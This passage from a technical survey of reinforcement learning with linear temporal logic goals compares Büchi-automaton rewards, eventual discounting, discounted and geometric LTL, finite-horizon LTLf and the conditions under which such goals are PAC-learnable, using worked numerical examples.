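The condition is unnecessary if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. That policy also reaches t with probability 1, and any policy that can fail reaches t with a lower probability, so every ζ works. But the difference in probability may be too small for a learner to detect. The researchers tested this with a model called "deferred", in which the agent chooses between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a region without any. The other has none until it reaches a region where the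 agent can satisfy the goal forever.

For small ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. The resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the goal with probability 0.5. As ζ approached 1, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the bad chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. For comparison, a chain with 20 accepting transitions scores 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

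The team tested 21 models, and in 19 of them the highest satisfaction probability is 1. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to choose ζ when every policy has some chance of failing.

### Why the scheme uses Büchi automata

An earlier method, by Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors, derives its rewards from a Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has several pairs of sets (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) and accepts a run if, for some i, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. The method selects one pair and gives a positive reward in Gᵢ and a negative one in Bᵢ.

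*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample on a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. One neighbouring cell is labelled g₀, the other is labelled g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. In each cell the agent can rest or go, and going takes it to one of the two adjacent cells, here with probability 1/2 each. The goal is to settle in g₀ or settle in g₁ without entering the forbidden cell.

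An agent that goes once and then rests succeeds with probability 1. But if the reward comes only from the pair for g₀, an agent that lands in g₁ goes again, and half the time it enters the forbidden cell. Its probability x of reaching g₀ satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3. Rewarding only the pair for g₁ leads to the same loss.

In 2022, Hahn and co-authors proved that using a Rabin automaton directly for this kind of learning, without extra memory, cannot work for every goal. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the problem in the grid because the agent can wait to see where it lands before it commits to g₀ or g₁.

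### Two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random ending with two discount factors. The agent receives 1 − γ₁ in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The discount is γ₁ for a step from an accepting state and γ₂ for any other step, with γ₁ < γ₂ < 1.

To see the connection with the random ending, set γ₂ to 1 for a moment. A run with K accepting visits then has the return

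(1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + … + γ₁ᴷ⁻¹) = 1 − γ₁ᴷ,

which is the probability of reaching t when ζ = γ₁. The two scores agree because a reward after k accepting visits has the weight γ₁ᵏ. If the run ended with probability 1 − γ₁ at each visit, γ₁ᵏ would also be the probability that it was still going after k visits. The difference for a learner is that the random ending gives it one reward at the end, after an average of 100 visits if ζ = 0.99, whereas the discounted version gives it a small reward at every visit.

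This is a case of Alur and colleagues' result that several discount factors can be merged into one. With γ₂ as the common discount, the simulator ends the run at each accepting state with probability 1 − γ₁/γ₂ and multiplies the reward there by γ₂/γ₁.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ₂ slightly below 1, because learning algorithms may otherwise converge to wrong values. As a result, the time between visits still has a small effect. Suppose a loop has m other steps between one accepting visit and the next. Its value v, starting from the accepting state, satisfies v = 1 − γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ᵐv, so

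v = (1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁γ₂ᵐ).

In their experiments, they used γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, which give these values:

| Steps between visits (m) | Value of the loop | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 1 |

A gamble with a 0.9 probability of reaching an accepting state and staying there forever has a value of 0.9. With these discount factors, the agent correctly prefers the loop if m is at most 112, but chooses the gamble if m is larger.

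The remedy is to move γ₂ towards 1 much faster than γ₁. The team proved that every policy's value converges to its satisfaction probability as both approach 1, provided that

(1 − γ₂) / (1 − γ₁) → 0.

The loss per step of waiting must become negligible compared with the loss per accepting visit. The proof also covers random waiting times. If the wait N averages m steps, the value is at least as high as in the formula, because the average of γ₂ᴺ is at least γ₂ᵐ by Jensen's inequality.

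The team tested the scheme on a robot that repeatedly checks on a baby and returns to its charger, and must alert an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton has 47 states, and its product with the 20-cell grid has 940 states. The robot learned a suitable policy from 100,000 episodes. Trips on such a small grid are short, so these discount factors distort the values very little.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rewards and discounts to automata with several accepting sets, each of which the run must visit infinitely often. For "alternate between rooms a and b", each room can have its own accepting set, so the robot can earn a reward for each room and not just for a full round. The robot must remember which sets it has yet to visit, or a deterministic policy may always choose the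 same room. The method therefore adds a list of unvisited sets to the automaton's state and resets the list after each round.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues set the discount outside accepting states to exactly 1 and gave the scheme the name eventual discounting. The agent receives 1 for each accepting visit, and the reward at step i has the weight Γᵢ = γᵏ, where k is the number of accepting visits before step i. The objective is to maximize

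E[Γ₀c₀ + Γ₁c₁ + Γ₂c₂ + …],

where cᵢ is 1 if the state at step i is accepting and 0 otherwise. Earlier work had come close to this: Alur and colleagues describe a version of the random-ending scheme with one discount below 1 and another equal to 1, which applies only at steps without a reward.

Multiply this expected return by 1 − γ and call the result the scaled value W(π). As before, V(π) is the satisfaction probability of policy π. The main lemma limits the difference between the two, in four steps:

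1. A run with K accepting visits has the return 1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). If the run satisfies the goal, K is infinite and the return is 1/(1 − γ).
2. Multiplying by 1 − γ and averaging over runs gives W(π) = V(π) + (1 − V(π)) · E[1 − γᴷ | the run fails]. The last term is never negative, so W(π) is at least V(π).
3. We can write γᴷ as e raised to the power −K log(1/γ). An exponential curve lies above its tangent, so γᴷ is at least 1 − K log(1/γ).
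4. Let O(π) be the expected number of accepting visits in the runs that fail. By step 3, the expectation in step 2 is at most log(1/γ) · O(π). Since 1 − V(π) is at most 1, we get

0 ≤ W(π) − V(π) ≤ log(1/γ) · O(π).

Now let π_γ be a policy with the highest scaled value, and V* the highest satisfaction probability. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that

V* − V(π_γ) ≤ 2 log(1/γ) · sup O,

where sup O is the supremum of O(π) over all the policies under consideration. For example, if no policy makes more than 10 accepting visits on average in its failing runs, then γ = 0.99 limits the loss to 0.20 and γ = 0.999 limits it to 0.02. Unlike a convergence result, this gives a bound for each particular γ.

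The factor 2 comes from allowing for an error in both the best policy and π_γ. It is unnecessary, because W(π) is never below V(π). For any policy π,

V(π) ≤ W(π) ≤ W(π_γ) ≤ V(π_γ) + log(1/γ) · O(π_γ).

So the loss is at most log(1/γ) · O(π_γ), and the only failing runs that affect this bound are those of the policy the agent ends up with.

For F b, the error disappears. The automaton has one accepting state, which it enters when b first holds and never leaves, so a failing run never visits it and O(π) = 0 for every policy. The scaled value then equals the satisfaction probability for every γ. At the river, waiting for the ferry scores 1 and jumping scores 0.9, even if the ferry comes only once in a million steps. The impossibility theorem for discounted rewards doesn't apply here because its proof relies on late rewards having little weight.

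This does not make F b easier to learn from samples, because the new objective is the satisfaction probability itself. The number of samples required in the mirror-image environments still grows without limit as p shrinks.

### When failing runs make many visits

The guarantee is useful only if sup O is finite. In a finite environment, some deterministic memoryless policy always has the highest scaled value, so we can restrict the comparison to the finitely many policies of this kind. Under each of them, a failing run makes a finite number of accepting visits on average before it settles in a region without accepting states. So sup O is finite, and the possible loss shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

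If policies may also choose at random, sup O can be infinite even in a tiny environment. Suppose an agent in an accepting state can stay there or leave for a dead end. A policy that leaves with probability x at each step fails with probability 1, but it makes 1/x accepting visits on average before it does. Since x can be arbitrarily small, this average has no upper limit.

Voloshin and colleagues point out that computers work with finite precision, so they can represent only finitely many policies, which makes sup O finite. But sup O may still be enormous. If a program can represent a policy that leaves with probability one in a trillion, sup O is at least a trillion, and the guarantee is not useful unless log(1/γ) is well below 10⁻¹². Voloshin and colleagues leave open which conditions would keep sup O finite in continuous environments.

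A rare fault in the environment can cause the same trouble for deterministic policies. Consider a choice between two policies:

- C goes round a loop that passes through an accepting state. After each visit, the loop breaks for ever with probability 0.001.
- D leads with probability 0.9 to an accepting state where the agent stays for ever. Otherwise it leads to a dead end with no accepting states.

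C satisfies the goal with probability 0, because the loop eventually breaks with probability 1. D satisfies it with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.99, their expected returns before scaling are:

- C: 1 + (0.99 · 0.999) + (0.99 · 0.999)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.98901), or about 91
- D: 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90

The agent chooses C. More generally, if the loop breaks with probability x after each visit, D has the higher value exactly when γ is above 1/(1 + 9x).

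| Chance x that the loop breaks | Average number of visits before it breaks | γ must be above about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.917 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9911 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9991 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.999991 |

As in the river example, every x above 0 has a suitable γ, but no single γ suits every x. Here, though, eventual discounting overvalues a policy that fails slowly, whereas ordinary discounting undervalues one that succeeds slowly. This error can also affect safety goals, because the automaton for G safe stays in its accepting state until the first unsafe step.

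The guarantee doesn't exclude this mistake. In this example O(C) is 1,000, so at γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss is about 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.05 only when γ is at least 0.999975, although the agent chooses D at any γ above 0.9911. The condition for the random ending is less demanding here, since with d = 0.9 and f_max = 1,000 it requires ζ to be above 0.9991.

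Even with the right γ, the learner still has to discover that the loop can break. The probability that it sees no break in 100 visits to the accepting state is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem is not PAC-learnable, and suspect that such cases are unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment. They add that when eventual discounting fails, it selects a policy that is hard to distinguish from a successful one. This is true of C for the first few hundred visits. C may be the better choice for a robot that will be out of service by then, but those visits alone do not satisfy GF b.

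### Choosing the discount factor

Alur and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers usually set the parameter to some large default value. According to Shao, one of the main obstacles to using such methods is that it is unclear how to choose the parameters on which existing algorithms' optimality guarantees depend.

A designer who knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities can calculate a safe value. The following calculation is a deduction from the bounds above, not a published result. Suppose the product has n states and no positive transition probability is below p. Under a deterministic memoryless policy, the run can always reach a set that it never leaves in fewer than n steps, and it does so with probability at least pⁿ. It therefore settles after at most n/pⁿ steps on average. A failing run makes all its accepting visits before then, so

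W(π) − V(π) ≤ (1 − γ) · n/pⁿ.

For a product with nine states and p = 0.1, keeping the loss to at most 0.05 requires 1 − γ to be at most about 5.6 × 10⁻¹². A much lower γ would work in most environments, but the designer cannot tell which ones without knowing more about them.

A very high γ also makes learning harder. With γ = 0.99, accepting visits after the first 1,000 contribute less than 0.005% of a successful run's return. With γ = 0.999991, they contribute about 99%, so the learner has to estimate the effects of much later events.

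### More than one solution to the Bellman equation

Algorithms such as Q-learning search for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, rather than adding up the rewards of infinite runs. In this equation, the value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation for a given policy has only one solution with an ordinary discount, but it can have infinitely many if the discount is 1 outside accepting states.

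Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show this with three states. From s₁, one action leads to an accepting state s₂ and the other to a non-accepting state s₃, and the agent then stays where it is for ever. With a reward of 1 − γ₁ in s₂, the equations are

v(s₂) = 1 − γ₁ + γ₁v(s₂) and v(s₃) = v(s₃).

The first equation gives v(s₂) = 1. The second holds for any v(s₃), although the correct value is 0. If the algorithm settles on v(s₃) = 2, the agent goes to s₃ and is certain to fail.

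Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the equation's only solution if every state in a rejecting set has the value 0. A set of states is rejecting if, under the policy, a run that enters it stays there forever, keeps moving between all its states, and never visits an accepting state.

They prove the result by writing the equation in matrix form, splitting the states into groups and showing that the matrices involved are invertible. A shorter proof is to take two solutions and show that their difference is zero everywhere. In a set that the run never leaves and that contains accepting states, the difference shrinks by the factor γ₁ from one accepting visit to the next, so it must be zero. In rejecting sets it is zero by assumption. From any other state, the run eventually enters one of these two kinds of set, so the difference is zero at that state too.

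A learner can't impose this condition directly because it doesn't know which sets are rejecting, so its starting values matter. Exact updates for a fixed policy leave the rejecting sets at 0 if every value starts at 0. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that if every value starts at 1, Q-learning can never lower any of them. With a neural network, starting at 0 may not be enough, because an update for one state also changes the values of others.

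Even the correct values may not identify a good policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a product with a single state and two actions, only one of which takes an accepting transition. Taking the other action once does no harm, since the agent can take the accepting action next time. Both actions therefore have value 1, but an agent that always chooses the other action never succeeds. The team's software avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value.

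Xuan and colleagues list eventual discounting and a 2023 method by Shao and Marta Kwiatkowska among the schemes that allow a discount of 1. The bound of Voloshin and colleagues remains correct because it concerns the policy that maximizes the true expected return, but a learning algorithm may not find that policy. Setting the discount outside accepting states just below 1 restores a unique solution and breaks the tie in favour of the accepting action, but it again penalizes long waits.

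### Use with neural networks

Rewards at accepting states are rare early in training because the agent must complete a whole round of the task by chance before it receives one. Voloshin and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing each step of experience. The automaton is fully known, so a program can work out what would have happened if the same step had begun in a different automaton state. When the robot in the building goes from the corridor to room b, the program stores the step three times, once each for "seek a", "seek b" and "round done". The copy for "seek b" earns a reward, even if the robot was looking for room a.

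The team tested this on five tasks, including a Pacman game, a simulated car on a circular track and a point that moves between coloured zones. Reusing experience sped up learning in every environment except the car simulator. The baseline was the same method without the extra copies, so the experiments do not show how much eventual discounting contributed. For the continuous environments, the team could not calculate the final satisfaction probability and judged the policies by their behaviour.

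In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) trained a single neural network to follow many formulas, including ones it had not seen in training. For a new formula, their program builds the automaton and searches it for paths to a cycle that contains an accepting state. It turns each path into a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The network estimates the value of each sequence from the agent's current position, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate until the automaton changes state. This works both for recurrent goals, such as GF blue ∧ GF green, and for tasks that end.

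They first extend the guarantee of eventual discounting to this setting, where the satisfaction probability and the number of accepting visits in failing runs are averaged over formulas. They then choose an ordinary discount for training because eventual discounting doesn't favor faster policies. For F a, it gives the same return to a policy that reaches a in 10 steps and one that takes 10,000. They accept that faster policies may have a slightly lower satisfaction probability, and report that their agents were faster and more successful than those of earlier methods.

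The drop in satisfaction probability depends on the environment. It is small if fast routes are about as safe as slow ones. But with an ordinary discount of 0.99, the agent chooses gamble B, which succeeds with a probability of only 0.51, over loop A, which is certain to succeed.

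## Discounted temporal logic and what it gives up

All the schemes described so far keep the LTL formula as the goal and look for rewards that agree with it. Other researchers kept LTL's syntax but changed the goal, replacing true and false with values between 0 and 1 that give later events less weight. An agent can learn the new goal from samples, but the new goal differs from the original, and the difference is large for recurrent goals.

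### Where the idea came from

Discounted logics began in model checking, where a program checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argued that a possible bug matters less the further in the future it is. They showed that with discounting, small changes in a system cause only small changes in its values, and that a program can compute these values to any precision. In *Model checking discounted temporal properties*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2005) extended the approach to CTL, a logic about branching futures, because a verdict of true or false is fragile when the model is imprecise.

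*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds a discounted "until" to LTL's ordinary operators. The discount can be any function of the waiting time i that decreases strictly to 0, such as λⁱ or 1/(i + 1). A designer can discount some operators in a formula and leave others as they are. The paper's main problem is to decide whether every run of a known system has a value above a given threshold. With exponential discounts this is PSPACE-complete, so it is no harder than model checking for plain LTL. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some problems undecidable.

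### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues designed geometric LTL for reinforcement learning. Each temporal operator in this logic has a fixed probability θ of expiring at each step. F p is true if p occurs before the operator expires, and G p is true if p holds until the operator expires. The value of a run is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula is true. For example, if p first holds at step n, F p has value (1 − θ)ⁿ, because the operator must go n steps without expiring. The chance of expiry is the same at every step, so the agent needs extra memory only to track events, not elapsed time.

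Random expiry removes the extreme sensitivity of plain LTL. Suppose the agent leaves a safe state with probability ε at each step. With θ = 0.1, Littman and colleagues calculate that G safe has a value of 0.1/(0.1 + ε), which is still 0.99 for ε = 0.001.

The original paper left the meaning of nested operators unclear. Yang and colleagues later defined it precisely by giving each operator its own random stream of expiry events. If all the operators have an expiry event at the same step, later steps cannot affect whether the formula is satisfied. The probability that this has not happened within H steps is (1 − θ₁θ₂…)ᴴ, which shrinks to zero as H grows. They used this to prove that geometric LTL is PAC-learnable. The horizon can still be long, since with two operators and θ = 0.01 for each, this probability falls below 0.05 only after about 30,000 steps.

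### The values of discounted formulas

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, took the logic of Almagor and colleagues from model checking to unknown environments. In their version, every temporal operator has a factor λ below 1. Write v(φ, w) for the value of φ on a sequence of labels w, and wᵢ for the part of w that starts at position i. The values are:

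- v(b, w) is 1 if b holds at the first position and 0 otherwise.
- v(¬φ, w) = 1 − v(φ, w).
- The value of φ ∨ ψ is the larger of the two values, and the value of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller.
- v(X φ, w) = λ · v(φ, w₁).
- v(φ U ψ, w) is the supremum, over all positions i, of the smallest of these numbers: λⁱ · v(ψ, wᵢ), and λʲ · v(φ, wⱼ) for each j < i.

F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL. If all the factors were 1, these rules would give the truth values of plain LTL. The value of a policy is the expected value of its runs.

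Nested operators can have different factors. In the table, λ belongs to the outer operator and μ to the inner one:

| Formula | Value of a run |
|---|---|
| F p | λⁿ if p first holds at step n; 0 if it never holds |
| G p | 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n; 1 if it never fails |
| FG p | The largest λⁿ(1 − μᵐ) among all stretches with p, where the stretch starts at step n and lasts m steps |
| GF p | 1 minus the largest λⁿ(1 − μᵐ) among all gaps without p, where the gap starts at step n and lasts m steps |

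If a stretch or gap never ends, μᵐ counts as 0. The outer factor determines how much an early start matters, and the inner factor determines how much the length matters.

The value of GF p thus depends on the single worst gap between visits, not the number of visits. This helps when an agent must choose between loop A, which is certain to return every second step, and gamble B, which reaches a permanent accepting state with probability 0.9. With both discount factors at 0.99 and values counted from the first visit, A has a value of 0.990 and B a value of 0.9, so the agent chooses A. A reward per visit would make it choose B. But if A's loop takes 12 steps, its value under the discounted logic falls to 0.896 and the agent chooses B.

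### Why these goals are learnable

If two runs have the same labels up to step T, the formula's values on them differ by at most λ_maxᵀ, where λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula. Negation, maximum and minimum cannot increase a difference. "Until" gives a weight of at most λ_maxⁱ to whatever starts at step i, and the runs still agree for another T − i steps, so the difference is at most λ_maxⁱ · λ_maxᵀ⁻ⁱ = λ_maxᵀ. Nesting operators therefore does not lengthen the horizon. With λ_max = 0.99, T = 299 is enough to keep the difference below ε = 0.05.

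Discounted formulas are therefore uniformly continuous, and the PAC algorithm that Alur and colleagues describe works like the general algorithm for uniformly continuous objectives. It cuts each run off after T steps, with T chosen so that λ_max^T is at most ε, treats all values beyond step T as 0, and gives the formula's value as a single reward at the end. Each state has to record only the labels seen so far, not the whole history of states and actions.

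The number of samples needed depends on the discount factors in the formula but not on the transition probabilities. In the paper's example, one of two actions in a safe state leaks with a small probability. If this probability is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.99, G safe has a value of about 0.9999 under the leaky action and 1 under the other. A learner that has never seen the leak therefore loses almost no value by choosing the leaky action.

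Like the general construction, this construction is far too large to use. With one atomic proposition and T = 299, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible lists of labels.

### One discount factor: a finite reward machine

If all the operators have the same factor λ, there is a much smaller representation. Alur and colleagues prove that a finite reward machine with discount factor λ can then give every run a return exactly equal to the formula's value. They build the machine from machines for the parts of the formula:

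- For an atomic proposition p, the machine reads the first label. It then pays 1 − λ at every step if p held, for a total of 1, and otherwise pays nothing.
- For ¬φ, it replaces every reward c in φ's machine with (1 − λ) − c.
- For X φ, it waits one step without paying and then starts φ's machine, which multiplies the total by λ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines side by side and pays just enough to keep its own total equal to the larger of theirs.
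- For F φ, it treats the formula as φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ ∨ … and starts a new copy of φ's machine at each step. Its own total always equals the largest total among the copies.

"Until" works like F, except that each new copy also tracks the smallest of several totals.

For F p, the machine gives no reward until p first holds at step n, then gives 1 − λ at every step from n on. The discounted sum of these rewards is λⁿ.

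The hard part is showing that the machine needs only finitely many states, since for φ ∨ ψ it must track how far one total is ahead of the other. After n steps, it stores this lead divided by λⁿ. Neither machine can add more than λⁿ to its total after that, so once the stored lead reaches 1, the machine that is behind can never overtake the other, and the new machine drops it. If both machines give the same reward at every step, the stored lead grows by a factor of 1/λ per step. With λ = 0.99, a stored lead of 0.01 reaches 1 after 459 steps.

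The construction also ensures that the rewards within any cycle are either all 0 or all 1 − λ. Once both machines are in such cycles, the stored lead either stays constant or soon reaches 1, so it takes only finitely many values. For F φ, the machine starts no new copies once its total reaches λⁿ, because the rewards from a copy started at step n total at most λⁿ.

It follows that some finite-memory policy is optimal. If the environment is known, standard methods such as linear programming can compute such a policy. If the environment is unknown, any learning algorithm for discounted rewards can work on the product of the environment and the reward machine.

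The memory an agent needs can still grow with λ. Suppose the agent can stay in a state where p holds or leave it permanently, and the formula is G p ∧ F ¬p. If it leaves after k steps, the value is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The value is highest when both are about 1/2, which takes 69 steps for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999. The agent needs memory to count these steps.

### Several discount factors: unlimited memory

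With different factors, no finite amount of memory may be enough. The example that Alur and colleagues use works like this. A robot waits at a door that opens with a fixed probability at each step. Behind the door is room a, where the robot can stay as long as it likes before moving to room b for good. The formula is

FG a ∧ F b,

where the F in FG a has the factor λ, and the other two operators have a larger factor μ. If the robot spends k steps at the door and m steps in room a, the value of the run is the smaller of

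λᵏ(1 − μᵐ) and μᵏ⁺ᵐ.

Staying longer in room a raises the first number and lowers the second, so the robot should leave when they are about equal. This happens when

μᵐ = 1 / (1 + (μ/λ)ᵏ).

The longer the robot waited at the door, the longer it should stay in room a. For λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the best stays are:

| Steps at the door | Best number of steps in room a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74 |
| 10 | 127 |
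| 50 | 475 |
| 100 | 948 |

A policy with finite memory cannot distinguish all possible waiting times, so it makes the wrong choice after some of them. Since each waiting time has a positive probability, the policy's expected value is below the best possible. If the two factors are equal, μ/λ is 1 and the best choice no longer depends on the waiting time. With both at 0.99, for example, the robot should always stay 69 steps.

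A robot that counts up to 29 steps at the door and treats all longer waits alike is within 0.05 of the best policy, because after 29 steps no run can have a value above 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Alur and colleagues note that there is always a finite-memory policy within ε of the best.

They left open whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy for discounted LTL with several discount factors, even when the environment is known. Cutting off the runs at a late enough step T gives a policy as close to optimal as desired, so the open question concerns exact optimality. It still appears to be open, although there is work on related problems. The earlier *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) covers nearly optimal schedules, in a logic that also has averages. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends discounted operators to formulas about the strategies of several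 agents. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) studies the probability that a Markov chain, an environment without choices, produces a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. It allows only one discount factor and has no policy to compute.

### What discounting does to a recurrent goal

Take GF p with both factors at 0.99, and compare two runs:

- In the first run, p holds for 300 steps and never again. The only gap starts at step 300 and never ends, so the value is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.951.
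- In the second run, p holds at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on for ever. The worst gap is the first, which starts at step 1 and lasts 9 steps. The value is 1 − 0.99(1 − 0.99⁹), or about 0.914.

The first run violates the original goal but has the higher value. These are the values of some other runs:

| When p holds | GF p in plain LTL | Value of discounted GF p |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | True | 1 |
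| For 300 steps, then never again | False | 0.951 |
| Every 10 steps, for ever | True | 0.914 |
| Every 10 steps up to step 250, then never again | False | 0.914 |
| Every 100 steps, for ever | True | 0.376 |
| Never | False | 0 |

The two values of 0.914 are exactly equal, because a gap that starts at step 251 can reduce a run's value only to 1 − 0.99²⁵¹, or about 0.920, and the first gap has already reduced it to 0.914. After step 250, the robot therefore gains nothing by returning. The reward machine reflects this by no longer starting new copies.

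Raising the factor to 0.999 corrects this comparison, giving the 300-step run a value of 0.259 and the run that returns every 10 steps a value of 0.991. But a run in which p holds for 4,714 steps and never again has a higher value than the run that keeps returning. No common factor works in every environment, because the discounted formula is equivalent to a discounted reward machine, and no such machine preserves the best policies for GF b in all environments.

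The same property that makes the goal learnable causes this error. If events after step T can change the value by at most ε, then a run in which p holds through step T and fails at every later step has a value within ε of the value of a run in which p always holds. Every uniformly continuous objective has such a T for each ε > 0, whatever its formula or discount.

The logic of Almagor and colleagues also has undiscounted operators, which allows a compromise. If only the F in GF p is discounted, the value is λ to the power of the longest wait for p. The run that returns every 10 steps still has a value of 0.914, because its longest wait is 9 steps, but the 300-step run now has a value of 0.

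This version is no longer learnable. In the mirror-image environments for GF b, the right action yields a value of 1 and the wrong action a value of 0, so the lower bound on the number of samples still applies. This version also works poorly in random environments. If a ferry comes with probability 0.5 at each step, a robot that keeps travelling back and forth will eventually wait longer than any given length of time, so the value is 0 with probability 1, even though the robot satisfies GF b.

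Geometric LTL has a similar problem with recurrence. Under the definition of Yang and colleagues, with θ = 0.01 for both operators, the 300-step run again has a value of 0.951, but the run that returns every 10 steps has only 0.507. Each gap gives the inner operator another chance to expire, whereas discounted LTL counts only the worst gap. Lowering θ equally for both operators hardly helps, since the second run's value approaches 10/19, or about 0.53. Lowering only the inner θ to 0.0001 raises that value to 0.991.

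### Losses and gains

Besides endless recurrence, a designer who switches to discounted LTL loses two other features of the original logic:

- Truth or falsity. No run satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p in plain LTL, but an agent that leaves at the right moment gets a value of about 0.5. Nor is a policy's value a probability of success. With a factor of 0.99, F b has a value of about 0.9 both for a robot that is certain to arrive after 10 steps and for one that arrives at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never.
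- Indifference to delay. Discounted F b gives a run that reaches b at step k the value λᵏ, the same as a single discounted reward on arrival. At the river, where the ferry is slow but certain to come, an agent with λ = 0.99 therefore jumps. Jumping is the correct choice for the discounted formula, but not for F b.

In return, the designer gains:

- Promptness. Plain F b does not distinguish between arriving after 10 steps and after 10,000. With λ = 0.99, the first has a value of 0.90 and the second a value of almost 0.
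- Degrees of failure. If the robot is bound to enter an unsafe state eventually, G safe has a satisfaction probability of 0 under every policy. The discounted version has a value of 0.63 if the failure comes at step 100 and 0.95 if it comes at step 300, so the agent has a reason to delay it.
- Learnability. A fixed number of samples is enough for every environment of a given size.

Discounted temporal logic works well when the task is to answer requests quickly or keep a machine running for as long as possible, but poorly when a robot must keep returning long after discounting has made its visits irrelevant.

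### A fixed horizon instead

Another way to make a goal learnable is to end every run after a fixed number of steps and use LTLf, which is LTL interpreted on finite sequences. Finite automata can then check any formula. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that recurrent goals have a different meaning on finite sequences.

On a finite sequence, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. GF p requires that at every step, p holds then or later. No step follows the last one, so p must hold there, and if it does, the requirement is also met at every earlier step. FG p requires that p holds from some step to the end, which is true exactly when p holds at the last step.

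Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, numbered 0 to 999. If p holds every 10 steps from step 0, it last holds at step 990, so both formulas are false. If p holds only at step 999, both are true. A robot could thus satisfy "visit the charging station again and again" with a single visit at the last step.

De Giacomo and Vardi point out that F and G keep a useful meaning when other connectives come between them. For example, G(request → F reply) still means that a reply follows every request before the run ends. But the designer must recheck such formulas for finite runs. A robot that alternates forever between rooms a and b satisfies G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a). On a finite run, the robot's last visit to one of these rooms isn't followed by a visit to the other, so the formula holds only if the robot never enters either room.

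*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) returns to infinite runs. It uses two logics that can express everything LTL can on such runs but still allow efficient techniques based on deterministic finite automata. These logics can express GF b with its original meaning, so the theorem that no algorithm can PAC-learn GF b applies again.

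## Learning with extra knowledge of the environment, or only in the limit

A designer who needs GF b in its original sense can keep the formula and accept a weaker guarantee about learning. The guarantee can assume the learner has information about the environment beyond the numbers of states and actions, or it can drop the limit on the number of samples and require only that the learner eventually succeeds.

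### Facts that put a floor under rare events

The proof that infinite-horizon goals are not PAC-learnable relies on making p, the exit probability in the two mirror-image environments, ever smaller without changing what the learner knows. This step fails if the learner knows anything that implies a positive lower bound on p.

The most direct such fact is a lower bound on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the environment. Suppose the learner knows that p_min is at least 0.01. If an action has a possible outcome, the probability of not seeing it in 459 tries is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. The learner can therefore treat an outcome as impossible if it hasn't occurred after 459 tries. It can then work out which transitions exist and use them to compute the end components.

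In 2014, Tomáš Brázdil and co-authors used p_min in an algorithm with PAC guarantees for reachability and described how to extend it to LTL. In 2019, Ashok and co-authors published an algorithm that a user can stop at any time to get lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of success. A 2022 method by Voloshin and co-authors covers LTL, but it needs both p_min and a simulator that can start from any state.

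These guarantees fail without warning if the lower bound on p_min is wrong. For example, suppose a robot is waiting for a ferry that comes with probability 0.001 per step, but its designer has told it that p_min is at least 0.01. The robot gives up after 459 steps without a ferry, and the probability that no ferry comes in that time is 0.63.

Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu assumed in 2014 that the learner knows which transitions are possible. In the mirror-image pair, this knowledge is enough to tell the environments apart, because a₁ can lead to h only in M₁. A small change to the pair removes this advantage. In the changed pair, when the right action moves the agent, it leads to h 90% of the time and to q 10% of the time, and the wrong action does the reverse. Both environments now have the same possible transitions. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments still add up to 1, and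 the best value in each is 0.9, so for ε below 0.4 no policy is within ε of the best value in both. The learner therefore has to wait for rare exits again to tell the environments apart.

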